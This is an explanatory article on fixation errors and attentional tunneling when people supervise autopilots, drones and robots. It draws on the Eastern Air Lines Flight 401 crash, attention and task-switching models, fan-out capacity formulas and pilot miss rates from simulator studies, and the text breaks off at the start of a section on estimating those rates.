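# Fixation errors in the human supervision of autonomous systems, and whether predictive displays can reduce them

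## What is a fixation error in the supervision of autonomous systems?

A person makes a fixation error when they keep attending to a task or display, or hold to a judgement, despite available cues that something else needs attention or that the judgement is wrong. Human-factors researchers have studied these errors in cockpits, operating theatres and nuclear control rooms. They also matter when one person supervises several drones, robots or software agents at once, because the supervisor must leave each one alone most of the time but still notice when it needs help. The best-known example is a 1972 airliner accident.

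On the night of 29 December that year, Eastern Air Lines Flight 401, a Lockheed L-1011 with 176 people aboard, was approaching Miami when a green cockpit light failed to come on. The light should have confirmed that the nose wheel was down and locked. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s *Aircraft Accident Report Eastern Air Lines, Inc. L-1011, N310EA* (1973), which drew on the cockpit voice and flight data recorders, the crew broke off the landing, climbed to 2,000 feet and flew west over the Everglades. The captain told the first officer to engage the autopilot. The first officer then pulled out the light's lens assembly, which jammed when he tried to put it back. The captain helped him with it and sent the second officer into a bay below the flight deck to check the wheel by eye. A maintenance specialist riding in the cockpit later went down to help.

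About five minutes before the crash the aircraft stopped holding its altitude. The Board thought the captain might have switched off altitude hold by accident, by pressing on the control wheel as he turned to speak to the second officer. One or both pilots later eased back the throttles, and the aircraft began to sink. At 23:40:38 a half-second chime signalled a deviation of 250 feet from the selected altitude. The captain and first officer were discussing the lens, and neither remarked on the sound. A minute later an approach controller, whose radar display showed the flight at 900 feet, asked how things were coming along. He knew the display sometimes gave false readings and did not mention the altitude. The crew asked to turn back to the airport. At 23:42:05 the first officer said, "We did something to the altitude." The aircraft hit the ground seven seconds later. The crash killed 99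 people, and two survivors later died of their injuries.

The only pre-impact defect the investigators found in the aircraft was a pair of burned-out bulbs in the landing-gear indicator. The altimeters and vertical-speed indicators would have shown the descent to anyone who looked. The Board concluded that the probable cause was the crew's failure to monitor the flight instruments during the last four minutes, and found that the captain had not made sure any pilot was watching the flight's progress.

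### Supervisory control

With the autopilot on, the crew of Flight 401 were supervising a machine that flew the aircraft. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan call this human supervisory control in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*. A person gives commands to a computer from time to time and receives feedback from it, while the computer runs the vehicle or process through its own sensors and actuators. They were writing about military networks, but the description also fits someone who assigns routes to delivery drones, or who sets tasks for several software agents and checks their work.

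A person supervising several vehicles must repeatedly look away from each one, and how long a vehicle can safely go without attention depends on how it behaves when left alone. *Executive Control*, a chapter of Wickens and McCarley's textbook *Applied Attention Theory*, contrasts a large aircraft in still air, which tolerates long neglect, with a light aircraft in turbulence, which does not. Switching between vehicles also takes time. In an experiment that the chapter describes, pilots lost more than a second when they switched between subtasks of controlling and supervising two simulated drones. The experimenters inferred this by comparing task times when pilots did the tasks singly and when they combined them. Cummings and colleagues report that operators of simulated Tomahawk missiles performed worse and understood the situation less well with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12, though the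 exact number is specific to that task.

The grasp of events that a supervisor needs is called situation awareness. In the usual account, by the engineer Mica Endsley, it has three levels: perceiving the cues that matter, understanding them, and projecting what will happen next. A supervisor whose drone has a low battery must read the gauge, realise that the charge will not cover the flight home, and foresee roughly where the drone will come down. The crew of Flight 401 failed at the first level. They did not take in the altimeter reading, so they could not foresee the crash.

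### Judgements that people fail to revise

Most later work follows a definition of fixation error that goes back to a 1990 paper by Véronique De Keyser and David Woods. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) restates it as a failure in which people "maintain an inappropriate judgment or action in the face of opportunities to revise". The error has to persist over time, so misreading a gauge and correcting oneself at the next glance does not count. The opportunities are cues, available or potentially available, that could have started a revision if the person had noticed them and interpreted them properly. Without this condition, the term would also cover people who were wrong only because they lacked information.

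Woods and colleagues stress that the first assessment in a fixation error tends to be appropriate to the partial evidence available early on, but people fail to revise it as the situation develops. They count the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 among the cases that seem to fit. A relief valve had stuck open, and no indicator showed this to the operators. According to Cummings and colleagues, hundreds of alarms went off within a very short time, and the operators concentrated on several wrong hypotheses while ignoring information that conflicted with them.

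It is harder to settle how available a cue has to be. Woods and colleagues describe a heart operation in which an infusion device let a drug that lowers blood pressure run freely into the patient. The device's alarm message implied that no drug was flowing. A physician switched the device off, but the drug kept running. The team then looked for other causes of the falling pressure, because a device that was off seemed unlikely to be responsible. They could have found the cause from the emptying drug bag, but an aluminium shield hid it. The team still treated the low pressure successfully, and the patient suffered no lasting harm. The physicians held a wrong belief for some time, but most of the signals available to them supported it. It seems too harsh to class their error with that of Flight 401's crew, who had working altimeters in front of them. Hindsight also makes availability harder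 to judge, because a cue that nobody could have picked out at the time may look obvious afterwards.

De Keyser and Woods described three patterns of fixation, all of which can be illustrated with one hypothetical example. An operator is supervising five drones surveying a coastline. Drone 3 has a failing motor, so it flies slowly and drains its battery faster than planned.

In "everything but that", she has many ideas but never the right one. She suspects a headwind, re-enters the route, changes the speed setting, then shuts down the camera to save power. Her behaviour seems incoherent to an onlooker because she jumps between remedies that have nothing to do with the motor.

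In a "this and nothing else" fixation, the operator is convinced that the wind is the cause. She sends the drone lower to find calmer air, then higher, then lower again, and checks the same weather feed each time. She may well see that nothing has improved. According to Woods and colleagues, people in this state often notice that their actions aren't working but continue anyway, and the repetition makes the pattern easy to recognise.

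In "everything is O.K.", she takes no action. She explains away the odd battery reading because gauges can read low in the cold, and the drone's lateness because the schedule was tight, then turns to the other four drones. This pattern is the hardest to judge because explaining a sign away is often correct. False alarms are frequent in many systems, and a supervisor who investigated every one would have little time for anything else. The Miami controller had this sort of reason to doubt a reading of 900 feet. He was wrong, but the aircraft crashed about half a minute after his question, and a mistake that brief hardly counts as a fixation.

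### Attention that stays too long

Aviation psychologists have a closely related term, attentional tunneling. Wickens (2005), in *Attentional Tunneling and Task Management*, presented it as one cause of breakdowns in managing several tasks. He defined it as keeping attention on one channel of information, diagnostic hypothesis or task goal for longer than is optimal, given the harm expected from neglecting other channels, hypotheses or tasks. *A Touchpad-Based Method for Inducing Attentional Tunneling* (Begault, Christopher and colleagues, 2016) quotes his definition in full.

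Because the standard is an expected cost, a person can fall short of it even when nothing goes wrong. Suppose each of the operator's other four drones independently has a 2 percent chance of developing a problem in any given minute. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 8 percent, over one minute, and 1 − 0.98¹⁶, or about 28 percent, over four. Multiplying that probability by the cost of a late response gives a rough expected cost of staying with drone 3. If that cost is greater than what she would gain from the extra time there, she is tunneling, even if all four drones fly on without trouble. Under the definition of Woods and colleagues, she has not made a fixation error in that case, because no cue called for a change.

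Real supervisors seldom have such figures. *Executive Control* describes Michael Freed's model, in which four things should govern a switch between tasks: urgency, importance, duration and the cost of switching. Urgency is the time left before the deadline minus the time the task takes, so a four-minute job due in five minutes leaves one minute to spare. The model sets out how people ought to choose, but according to the chapter, nobody appears to have fully tested how closely they follow it. "Longer than optimal" is therefore a usable standard in an experiment, where the researcher sets the costs, but a much looser one in an accident inquiry.

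The central difference is that De Keyser and Woods were concerned with a judgement that a person does not revise, and Wickens with attention that a person does not move. Either can happen without the other. When the operator explains away drone 3's battery reading, she still attends to all five drones but fails to revise her judgement about one of them. Suppose instead that she correctly identifies the failing motor, then spends four minutes choosing a landing site while drone 5 flashes a request for permission to cross a flight path. Her judgement about drone 3 is correct, but she has attended to it for too long. Since the request was a visible cue, this lapse is also a fixation error in the broad sense that includes persisting with a task.

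Researchers do not always use the terms this neatly. Wickens's definition mentions hypotheses, which are a kind of judgement, and Woods and colleagues regard fixation as fundamentally a problem in the control of attention. Begault and colleagues give "cognitive fixation" as another term for tunneling, and the dissertation *A Comparison of Compellingness Versus Difficulty in Attentional Tunneling Effects* (2025) defines tunneling as attentional fixation on one task or channel that leads to neglect of others. Flight 401 fits both ideas. The crew kept their attention on the light, and they held on to their belief about the altitude despite a chime and more than two minutes of contrary instrument readings. Five seconds before impact, the first officer was still asking whether they were at two thousand feet.

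### Related lapses

Fixation differs from distraction in that it keeps attention from returning to a task after something has drawn it away. The NTSB wrote of distraction in the case of Flight 401, but noted that distractions in flight are usually harmless, partly because they are short. The unlit indicator light began as an ordinary distraction of this kind. Fixation also differs from forgetting. In Los Angeles in 1991, an air-traffic controller positioned an aircraft on an active runway, turned to several unrelated matters and never came back to it. The aircraft was still there when another came in to land. *Executive Control* presents this as a failure of task management, and its account does not suggest that any one of those matters had absorbed the controller.

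Loss of vigilance is a decline in alertness during long, uneventful watching. The operator misses a signal without being absorbed in anything else. Cummings and colleagues mention one remedy, turning the automation off for a while every hour so that the operator has to take manual control. The extra work would not help an operator who was already engrossed in one drone.

Overtrust means relying on automation more than its performance warrants, regardless of where the operator is looking. Cummings and colleagues discuss the Patriot missile system, which shot down a British and an American aircraft in 2003. In its automatic mode, operators have about 15 seconds to veto a launch, which leaves little time for the persistence that marks a fixation. Overtrust can still make a fixation more likely. Wickens lists automation-induced complacency among the conditions that produce tunneling, and the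 NTSB thought that crews who relied on automatic systems were letting more pressing cockpit tasks draw their attention from the instruments.

Someone busy with a task may also overlook an unexpected object, which psychologists call inattentional blindness, or fail to hear an unexpected sound, which they call inattentional deafness. Change blindness is the failure to notice that something in a scene has changed. Any of these lapses may last only a second. They can be part of a fixation, as when the crew of Flight 401 failed to hear the chime, but an operator who misses a change on a crowded map and catches it on the next scan has not fixated. An operator who overlooks a problem because she never learned that a failing motor drains the battery has not fixated either, since she lacks the knowledge to recognize it.

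People can also fail by jumping from one thread of a problem to another without coordination, which the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner called "thematic vagabonding." Woods and colleagues see a conflict between avoiding this and avoiding fixation, because people who keep shifting their attention may never form a coherent picture, while those who don't may miss the cue that would change it. An interface that only made supervisors switch more often could therefore replace fixation with thematic vagabonding.

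Eye-tracking researchers use "fixation" in a different sense, to mean a brief pause of the gaze on one spot, which is a normal part of seeing. In *A Simulation Study of Passing Drivers' Responses to the Autonomous Truck-Mounted Attenuator* (2022), a driving-simulator experiment, the median gaze fixation lasted 233 milliseconds. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (2024), a study of pilots supervising many delivery drones, counted gaze fixations in each area of interest, a marked region of the screen. With more drones active, 73 percent of gaze fixations fell on the four main areas, compared with 65 percent with fewer. These percentages show where the pilots looked, but not whether anyone looked there too long. *Attune* (2026), a paper on the attention of robot operators, points out that an eye tracker alone cannot determine why a person's gaze moved, and the same limit applies to why it stayed.

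A predictive interface element is a part of the display that shows or acts on a forecast of the system's state, the operator's workload or a lapse the operator is likely to make. In the coastal survey, it might be a mark on the map where drone 3's battery will run out, or a warning that the operator is about to overlook drone 5.

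## Why do operators stay with one task while others need them?

An operator may neglect drone 5 because she never looks at its part of the screen. Or she may see that it needs attention and stay with drone 3 anyway. Psychologists have built separate models of where people look and which task they choose, and each explains part of the problem. Lack of time explains another part, because even an operator who chooses well can attend to only a limited number of vehicles.

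### Where people look

The best-known model of looking is SEEV, which Wickens and others developed largely from studies of pilots. The letters stand for salience, effort, expectancy and value. In its common form the model is a weighted sum:

A = sS − fEF + xEX + vV

A is the attractiveness of an area of interest, and the small letters are weights that the modeller sets. Salience (S) is how strongly the area catches the eye, for instance by its brightness or contrast. Effort (EF) is the work of moving the eyes and head there from where the person is looking. It is subtracted because it makes the move less likely (Zabala, 2020, *Validating the STOM Model Using MATB II and Eye-tracking*). Expectancy (EX) is how often the viewer expects new information in the area. Value (V) is a task's importance multiplied by the area's relevance to that task. Some versions multiply expectancy by value instead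 of adding them.

In a simulation, the computer recalculates these sums about three times a second. The simulated gaze then moves or stays put in proportion to each area's attractiveness (Wickens, Gutzwiller and Santamaria, 2015, *Discrete task switching in overload*).

Suppose all the weights are 1 and the scores run from 0 to 3. The operator is looking at drone 3's panel, which changes constantly: S = 1, EF = 0, EX = 3 and V = 2, for a total of 6. Drone 5's panel is on the far side of the screen and seldom changes, though the drone's task is more important: S = 1, EF = 2, EX = 1 and V = 3, for a total of 3. The probability that she looks at drone 5 next is 3/9, or 33 percent. A flashing symbol that raised drone 5's salience to 3 would increase this to 5/11, or 45 percent. Moving its panel next to drone 3's, so that looking there took no effort, would do the same.

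Expectancy and value are good reasons to look somewhere, whereas salience and effort can keep operators from looking where they should. But expectancy can also mislead. Operators seldom look at a drone that has flown without incident for an hour, which is sensible while it keeps flying normally but means they may miss a problem when one develops.

People quickly adjust where they look when they can see how often things happen. In *Attention control in a demanding dynamic time-sharing environment*, Kulomäki, Oksama and colleagues (2021) asked 19 students to watch four moving pointers and reset each one as it reached a target. An accurate reset earned ten points, and mistimed or overdue resets lost points. The fastest pointer reached its target about every 3 seconds and the slowest about every 12. Nobody told the students which pointer mattered most, yet from the first trials they gave the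 fastest one the most attention. In a second experiment, 18 other students adapted almost as fast when the pointers changed places after every one-minute trial.

The students' looking still wasn't ideal. One rule from visual sampling theory is to look at a display twice as often as events occur on it. The students looked at the busiest pointer less often than this rule recommends, and at the two slowest more often. A rival rule recommends only one look per event, which would mean they looked at all four pointers too often. Researchers therefore have to decide how often a person should look at a display before they can call it neglected.

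### How the current task holds people

Wickens's group adapted SEEV, which concerns areas of a screen, into a model of how people choose between tasks, called Strategic Task Overload Management (STOM). STOM describes someone who is too busy to do two tasks at once. At short intervals, the simulated operator either stays with the current task or switches, with probabilities assigned by the model. A waiting task is more attractive if it is easy, interesting, important or announced by a salient signal. Interest and importance also make the current task harder to leave, but salience does not, because a person already doing a task needs no signal to start it.

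The model starts from a general reluctance to switch tasks. In a 2015 meta-analysis, Wickens and colleagues combined 25 estimates from experiments in which people could choose when to switch. On average, people stayed with their current task 60 percent of the time, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 58 to 62 percent. In many of these experiments, people were told to do both tasks equally often and to switch at random, but they still tended to repeat the task they were on.

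This reluctance is well established but too weak to explain a long fixation. In the model, the operator can make a decision about every 0.7 seconds, based on the shortest time that pilots spent on any task in a flight simulator. If she stays with a probability of 0.6 each time, her average stay is 1/0.4 = 2.5 decisions, or less than two seconds. To have a 50 percent chance of staying with drone 3 for four minutes, she would have to choose it with a probability of about 0.998 at every decision. The 60 percent figure comes from experiments that mostly involved choices a second or less apart, so it may not apply to longer tasks. Either way, something about the task itself must keep her on it.

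Task difficulty is the factor with the best evidence. A meta-analysis of 11 experiments found that people chose the easier of two tasks 63 percent of the time, give or take 5 points, but it included too few studies to tell whether people also leave hard tasks sooner. In *Time Sharing Between Robotics and Process Control*, Wickens, Gutzwiller and colleagues (2016) later found that people spent longer on harder tasks. An operator may therefore put off a hard problem but find it difficult to leave once she has started.

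The evidence on interest is thinner, because the meta-analysis relied on one study, in which people choosing between search databases preferred those they found interesting to those they found easy. *Executive Control* adds that real phone conversations disrupted drivers more than artificial tasks that demanded similar mental work but had no interesting content. For salience, Wickens and colleagues cite an intensive-care study in which a visible reminder gave a task a 28 percent advantage over one without.

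Researchers use the term "priority neglect" for the surprising finding that a task's priority, which ought to matter most, had no influence on switching. The first experiment of the 2016 paper found this when participants worked on a battery of four computer tasks. Zabala repeated this kind of test with an eye tracker and again found an effect of difficulty but none of priority. Zabala also describes an experiment in which researchers told participants which task to put first while keeping difficulty and other properties the same. The instruction changed neither how often people switched nor how long they spent on each task.

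People probably do not ignore importance in general. Kulomäki's students followed priorities closely, but the important pointer was also the busiest, and they lost points whenever they left it too long. In SEEV's terms, expectancy may explain much of their attention to it. In a simulator study described in *Executive Control*, trained pilots also took account of importance, dropping the least important of 19 tasks first as their workload rose. However, they did not reschedule the most important tasks as well as they could have, perhaps because planning takes effort that they needed for flying. A spoken instruction that drone 5 matters most may have little effect on an overloaded operator if nothing on the screen reminds her of it.

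The 2016 paper's second experiment is the strongest support for the model as a whole. *Visual attention allocation between robotic arm and environmental process control*, by Wickens, Vieanne and colleagues, describes how 56 people divided their attention between a simulated space robot arm and a spacecraft's environmental control system. The arm was either manual or highly automated, and the environmental system sometimes developed faults, which a decision aid helped people to repair until the aid failed without warning. These variations made eight conditions. The model used participants' own ratings of the tasks and accounted for more than 95 percent of the variance in how they divided their attention. The fit is close, but it is based on only eight averages. It shows that the model can predict how a group will divide its time, which is easier than predicting when one operator will fail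 to check the other task.

### Stress and overload

Neither model includes fear. In 1959 the psychologist J. A. Easterbrook proposed that people use a narrower range of cues as they become more aroused. They stop using irrelevant cues first, so mild stress may improve concentration, but as stress grows they stop using relevant ones too. An operator whose drone was sinking towards a crowded beach might watch its altitude closely and lose track of the rest of the map.

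Heavy workload can narrow attention even when the operator is not afraid. According to *Executive Control*, people act in more stereotyped ways when a task overloads the mental processes they use to suppress habits and choose between actions. Switching tasks uses the same processes, so people with the least spare capacity may switch least. Gutzwiller, Wickens and Clegg (2014), in *Workload overload modeling*, found that greater difficulty reduced switching among four tasks, even though participants could switch freely. Wickens and colleagues see a parallel in bilingual speakers. Fluent bilinguals changed language 35 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for people who were much stronger in English than in Spanish. Wickens and colleagues suggest that under heavy load, switching might sometimes fall so low that it amounts to tunneling. This is plausible, but it extrapolates far from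 a modest laboratory effect, and these studies measured the effect of difficulty, not of stress.

### Absorption in diagnosing a fault

Diagnosing a fault in a machine holds an operator's attention because the work is difficult and often interesting. The operator is also keeping half-tested ideas in memory and may lose them by looking away.

People prefer to leave a task at a stopping point, such as the end of a paragraph, where they have little to remember. *Executive Control* gives the example of someone dialling a phone number they have just heard, who will be reluctant to stop halfway because they may forget the remaining digits. Interruptions in the middle of a subtask can be disruptive, and in one study some people had to start the interrupted task again from the beginning. A diagnosis has few good stopping points, because ruling out one cause leads straight to the next. The operator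 who has just found that drone 3's battery is fine will want to test the motor while she still remembers the readings.

The chapter describes situations in which researchers have observed people tunneling, including troubleshooting and using highly realistic three-dimensional displays, such as a flight path drawn as a tunnel in the sky. In both cases people missed important events elsewhere.

### Garden-path problems

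Some faults are garden-path problems, in which early cues point strongly to a plausible but wrong answer and later, usually weaker cues point to the right one. Woods and colleagues stress that people who get these problems wrong don't lack knowledge, but are applying a usually reliable way of reasoning to a problem it doesn't suit. They may fail to recall what they know, struggle to think of another explanation, or prefer a single cause when there are several.

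An operator who reasons correctly can still hold the wrong belief after several cues against it. Suppose that headwinds slow drones four times as often as failing motors do, and that the first cue is a gust warning, which is five times as likely if wind is the cause. The odds in favour of wind are then 4 × 5 = 20 to 1. Each later cue is twice as likely if the motor is failing. If these cues are independent, the first four lower the odds to 10 to 1, 5 to 1, 2.5 to 1 and 1.25 to 1, so an operator who has seen all four is still right to think wind the more likely cause. The motor becomes more likely only with the fifth.

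An operator goes wrong if she gives the later cues too little weight. If she half explains each one away, so that it shifts the odds by a factor of 1.2 instead of 2, she will need 17 of them to change her mind. An observer can't tell this failure to revise from careful reasoning until the fifth cue, when a careful operator would change her mind.

However, she can blame the wind and still check the motor. After two of the later cues, the chance of a motor fault is already one in six. If testing the motor takes ten seconds and losing the drone would be expensive, she should test it then, well before she thinks the motor is the probable cause.

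### How one long stay delays the other vehicles

So far the operator has had a choice of where to attend. Time limits how many vehicles she can look after even if she always chooses well. The usual estimate of that number is called fan-out:

FO = NT/IT + 1

NT is neglect time, how long the operator can leave a vehicle alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. IT is interaction time, how long the operator needs to bring the vehicle back to that level. If each drone can fly alone for 120 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention, fan-out is 120/30 + 1 = 5. While one drone flies alone, the operator has time to deal with four others. The formula assumes that the vehicles are alike and work independently.

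Five drones is a ceiling because each drone goes through a 150-second cycle, and five 30-second interactions fill the whole cycle. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites studies in which performance deteriorated markedly once operators were busy more than 70 percent of the time. Three drones would keep this operator busy 60 percent of the time, and four would raise that to 80 percent.

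Cummings and Mitchell also point out that vehicles have to wait. A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because she hasn't noticed that it needs her. They add this waiting time, WT, to the time each interaction takes:

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

With 20 seconds of waiting per interaction, fan-out falls to 120/50 + 1 = 3.4, which in practice means three drones.

Staying too long with one task can make all the others wait. Suppose an operator supervises five drones that need attention in turn, one every 30 seconds. She should finish with drone 3 after 30 seconds but stays for 90, so drone 4 waits an extra minute. She then reaches drones 5, 1 and 2 a minute late as well.

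Spare time in the cycle reduces the delay. If she had only four drones, with the same intervals and a 30-second gap at the end of each cycle, drone 4 would wait 60 seconds and drones 1 and 2 would wait 30 each. The total delay would fall from 240 seconds to 120. In practice the delays could also grow, since a drone that has drifted off course while waiting may take more than 30 seconds to correct.

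Cummings and Mitchell measured waiting times in an experiment with 12 people, most of whom had flying experience. Each supervised four simulated military drones in two 30-minute sessions, one with 7 events that required replanning and one with 13. Three people used each of four versions of a planning aid. When the researchers put the measured waits into the formula, predicted capacity in the busier session fell by 36 percent even when the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator objected, and by up to 67 percent with the other versions of the aid.

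Most of the waiting, 63 percent in the easier session and 72 percent in the harder one, happened because operators did not realise that a drone needed them. The researchers counted a wait this way when a problem was present and the operator was not engaged in any other task. Excess time spent on one drone would therefore tend to be recorded as interaction time, or as queueing by the others. The experiment shows that unnoticed problems take up much of a supervisor's capacity, but not how much of the loss came from operators focusing too long on one drone. The differences between the aids are also uncertain, because three people tested each version.

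*Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) reports a deeper weakness in fan-out. Twelve people directed teams of two, four, six or eight simulated robots that collected objects from a maze. After eight minutes, the maze "blew up" with any robots still inside. The number of objects collected levelled off at six robots, while robot losses rose between four and six, so the practical limit was somewhere in that range. The researchers then checked whether measurements from one team size would have predicted that limit.

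The simple formula gave a different prediction for each team size because neglect time, the time each robot spends alone, changed. People with two robots kept correcting their routes, so neglect time was short. People with eight left each robot alone until it reached its goal. Neglect time therefore depended partly on the operator's habits and the goals she set, but in the formula it is a fixed property of the robot. Adding waiting times made the predictions more consistent but too low. People also became worse at choosing the robot that most needed help as the team grew, which the simple formula leaves out.

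Fan-out is therefore best used as a rough limit. Its components have proved more useful than the single number, and researchers have since used them to build a real-time warning model.

### When is staying the best policy?

Staying with one task for a long time can be the right choice, because switching between tasks takes time. Suppose that drone 5 signals for help while the operator is working on drone 3. Helping drone 5 will take 30 seconds, and if she leaves drone 3 she will need another 20 seconds to remember where she was. Leaving now therefore delays drone 3 by 50 seconds, while staying delays drone 5 by however long the work on drone 3 still takes. If a second of delay is equally harmful for both, she should finish with drone 3 first when it needs less than 50 more seconds, and otherwise leave. If delay is twice as harmful for drone 5, the limit is 25 seconds.

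The rule is simple when she knows how much work remains, but during a diagnosis she usually doesn't. If she keeps believing that the answer is 40 seconds away, she will decide to stay each time she considers switching, and each decision will look reasonable. After five minutes she has made a serious error, though she never chose to neglect drone 5 for that long.

Experiments also suggest that how long an operator stays with a task is a poor guide to how well the operator is performing. In the first experiment by Kulomäki and colleagues, the better performers looked at the busiest pointer for longer at a time during the first third of the session, possibly because they were learning how it behaved. But in the simulator study described in *Executive Control*, the better pilots switched between tasks more quickly. Long looks may help someone who is learning a task and hinder someone who already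 knows it, but this is only a guess because the two studies differ in many other ways.

When an operator leaves a task also matters. In *The Role of Individual Differences in Executive Attentional Networks and Switching Choices*, Gutzwiller, Wickens and Clegg had participants use a joystick to keep a drifting marker on target while other tasks competed for attention. A good time to leave was when the marker was close to the target and not moving away. A separate test measured how well each person ignored distracting information. In the harder version of the joystick task, people who did well on this test left more often at good moments than at bad ones, while those who did poorly showed no such preference. Test scores did not predict how often people switched overall. The comparison included only 27 people and the correlation was modest (r = −0.38, p = 0.05), so the finding needs to be replicated.

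Models of computational rationality formalize these trade-offs. They assume that people do as well as they can with limited eyesight, memory and information. *Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control* (Jokinen, Ebel and Kujala, 2025) applied the idea to drivers who look away from the road to search for something on an in-car screen.

Their model has three learning programs. One drives, another searches the screen, and a supervisor decides which of the two uses the eyes. The driving program loses a point for every tenth of a second off the road and loses points for driving much faster or slower than the speed limit. The search program loses points for the time it takes and gains some for finishing. The supervisor tries to maximise the combined score, with driving counted five times as heavily as the search.

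To decide, the supervisor compares the values of the two tasks. The value of a state s is the total reward that a program can expect from then on if it acts as well as possible:

V(s) = max E[R + γV(s′)]

Here R is the next reward, s′ is the state that follows, E is the expected value, and the maximum is over the available actions. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

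While the simulated driver looks at the screen, the model estimates the car's position from memory. At each step, it adds the variance due to imperfect steering and imperfect timing to the variance already there:

σ²(next) = σ²(now) + σ²(steering) + σ²(timing)

During the search, the driver becomes steadily less sure where the car is. The expected value of driving falls because the car becomes more likely to leave the road, while the value of the search rises as the target gets closer. Moving the eyes takes 0.2 seconds in each direction, so very short looks waste time. The supervisor learns to look back at the road before the expected loss outweighs the gain from continuing the search.

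The best length of a look therefore depends on how fast the neglected task deteriorates. The model predicts longer looks at the screen on straight roads and shorter ones in curves or at high speed. It also predicts longer looks when lane-centering assistance is steering, because the driver has learned that the car will probably stay in its lane. A person who stays with a second task longer in one situation than in another can be acting sensibly in both.

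Jokinen and colleagues first fitted the model to data from a driving simulator, where people drove at 60 or 120 kilometres per hour while searching a screen. It accounted for 89 percent of the variance in the average length of looks away from the road across eight conditions. They then applied it without further adjustment to 27,676 episodes of touchscreen use from more than 100 Mercedes-Benz test cars, where it accounted for 97 percent of the variance across three speed ranges, with and without lane centering. The model captured how drivers adapt better than how long they look away. Its typical error in the test cars was 1.7 seconds, compared with 0.11 in the simulator, and the looks it predicted were too long with lane centering and too short without it.

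A driver who is rational in this sense can still be unsafe. Jokinen and colleagues say that looking at a screen while driving need not be wise. In their illustrative 14-second run, the car leaves the road even though the supervisor is following its learned policy. Under that policy, the simulated driver takes a small risk to finish the search, and this sometimes goes wrong. An observer who saw only that run might call it a fixation error, but looking away from the road could have been a good decision given the information available to the simulated driver.

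The model also shows how a sensible policy can go wrong. The supervisor relies on its estimate of how quickly driving gets worse without attention. If that estimate is too optimistic, the supervisor will stay with the screen too long while still doing what it calculates to be best. A drone operator has a harder estimate to make. The simulated car drifts gradually on an empty road whose layout the driver knows, so the danger of looking away grows in a regular way that the model can learn. A drone's motor can fail at any moment, and an operator who has learned from a hundred uneventful flights that drone 5 can safely wait will have no reason to check it sooner when its motor fails.

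## How is fixation recognised, and how often does it occur?

Observers must infer a fixation error from an operator's behaviour. They can record where she looked, what she did and what she missed, but must judge whether she stayed with something for too long. People make that judgement most readily, and are most likely to get it wrong, after an accident.

### Accident reports

Accident investigators already know the outcome and which cue mattered when they search the record for the moment when someone should have noticed that cue. This exposes them to hindsight bias, the tendency to overrate how predictable an event was once one knows that it happened. The bias also affects how they judge decisions. If drone 5 has crashed, the operator's decision to stay with drone 3 looks worse than it would have if drone 5 had landed safely.

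Accident files are a biased sample as well. Suppose operators stay with one drone for four minutes on 1,000 occasions, and another drone crashes on 10 of those occasions. The files will describe those 10 long stays and none of the other 990. Someone who read only the files might conclude that a long stay nearly always ends in a crash.

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a US group from industry and government, analysed 18 accidents and serious incidents in which crews had lost track of their aircraft's flight path or automation. Mumaw and Billman report in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* that in every case the crew's attention had first shifted away from managing the flight path. This result is not conclusive, because the events were selected for lost awareness and there was no comparison group of uneventful flights. The shifts had different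 causes. Some crews had decided to do something else, such as paperwork, while others were spatially disoriented. Other contributing factors included poor alerts, impaired crews and a weak understanding of the autopilot.

Accident reports cannot supply a miss rate either. For *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) had planned to use NTSB reports to study how often pilots miss unexpected events. They found that pilots in the most relevant accidents had nearly always noticed the problem eventually, as the first officer of Flight 401 did seven seconds before impact. Without video or eye tracking, they could rarely tell when the pilots had noticed, so they used simulator experiments instead.

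### Surprises in the simulator

In simulator studies, researchers decide beforehand which event matters and count how many participants notice it. A NASA-funded project pooled experiments on off-nominal events, meaning unexpected departures from normal operation. Its papers give the total as 34 or 35 studies, of which 25 or 26 reported usable miss rates. The events included an aircraft on the runway, a warning light and a faulty instruction from air traffic control. All were clearly detectable, and nobody had told the pilots to expect them.

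The researchers combined the studies by dividing the total number of misses by the total number of events, so larger studies counted for more. For example, if pilots missed 1 of 5 events in one study and 30 of 50 in another, the pooled rate would be 31 of 55, or 56 percent. Across all conditions, pilots missed 32 percent of the events.

The table shows the main comparisons from *Predicting the Unpredictable* (Hooey, Wickens and colleagues, 2009). A head-up display projects flight data into the pilot's forward view. A highway-in-the-sky display draws the flight path in perspective, and in these studies it was always on the instrument panel. A clearance is an instruction from air traffic control.

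| Condition | Missed | Compared with | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First unexpected event | 48% | Later unexpected events | 29% |
| First event outside the window | 50% | Later events outside the window | 23% |
| Event inside the cockpit | 39% | Event outside the window | 29% |
| Flying with a head-up display | 39% | Flying without one | 31% |
| Outside event, flying with a highway-in-the-sky display | 45% | Outside event, flying without one | 22% |
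| First outside event, flying with a highway-in-the-sky display | 55% | First outside event, flying without one | 33% |
| Faulty clearance sent as text only | 69% | Faulty clearance sent as text and voice | 38% |

The highway-in-the-sky results are the most relevant to fixation. Pilots with a compelling picture of their route on the panel missed about twice as many events outside the window. Hooey and colleagues attribute this to less time looking outside and to tunneling on the display. The display may also account for part of the difference between first and later surprises in the table (50 and 23 percent), because studies of first surprises used it more often.

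The figures for location are less certain. *Predicting Pilot Performance in Off-Nominal Conditions* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009), from the same project, reported the opposite pattern, with pilots missing 55 percent of outside events and 19 percent of those on a head-down display. However, its conclusion refers to a general advantage for events in the forward view, which agrees with the table. The table is probably right, but the conflict is a reason to treat this comparison with caution.

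These rates include every failure to notice an event, whether or not the pilot was fixated on something else. The project also left out events that pilots could recognise only by combining several cues, so it provides little evidence about people who notice the cues but keep believing the wrong diagnosis.

### Why one surprise per person leaves rates uncertain

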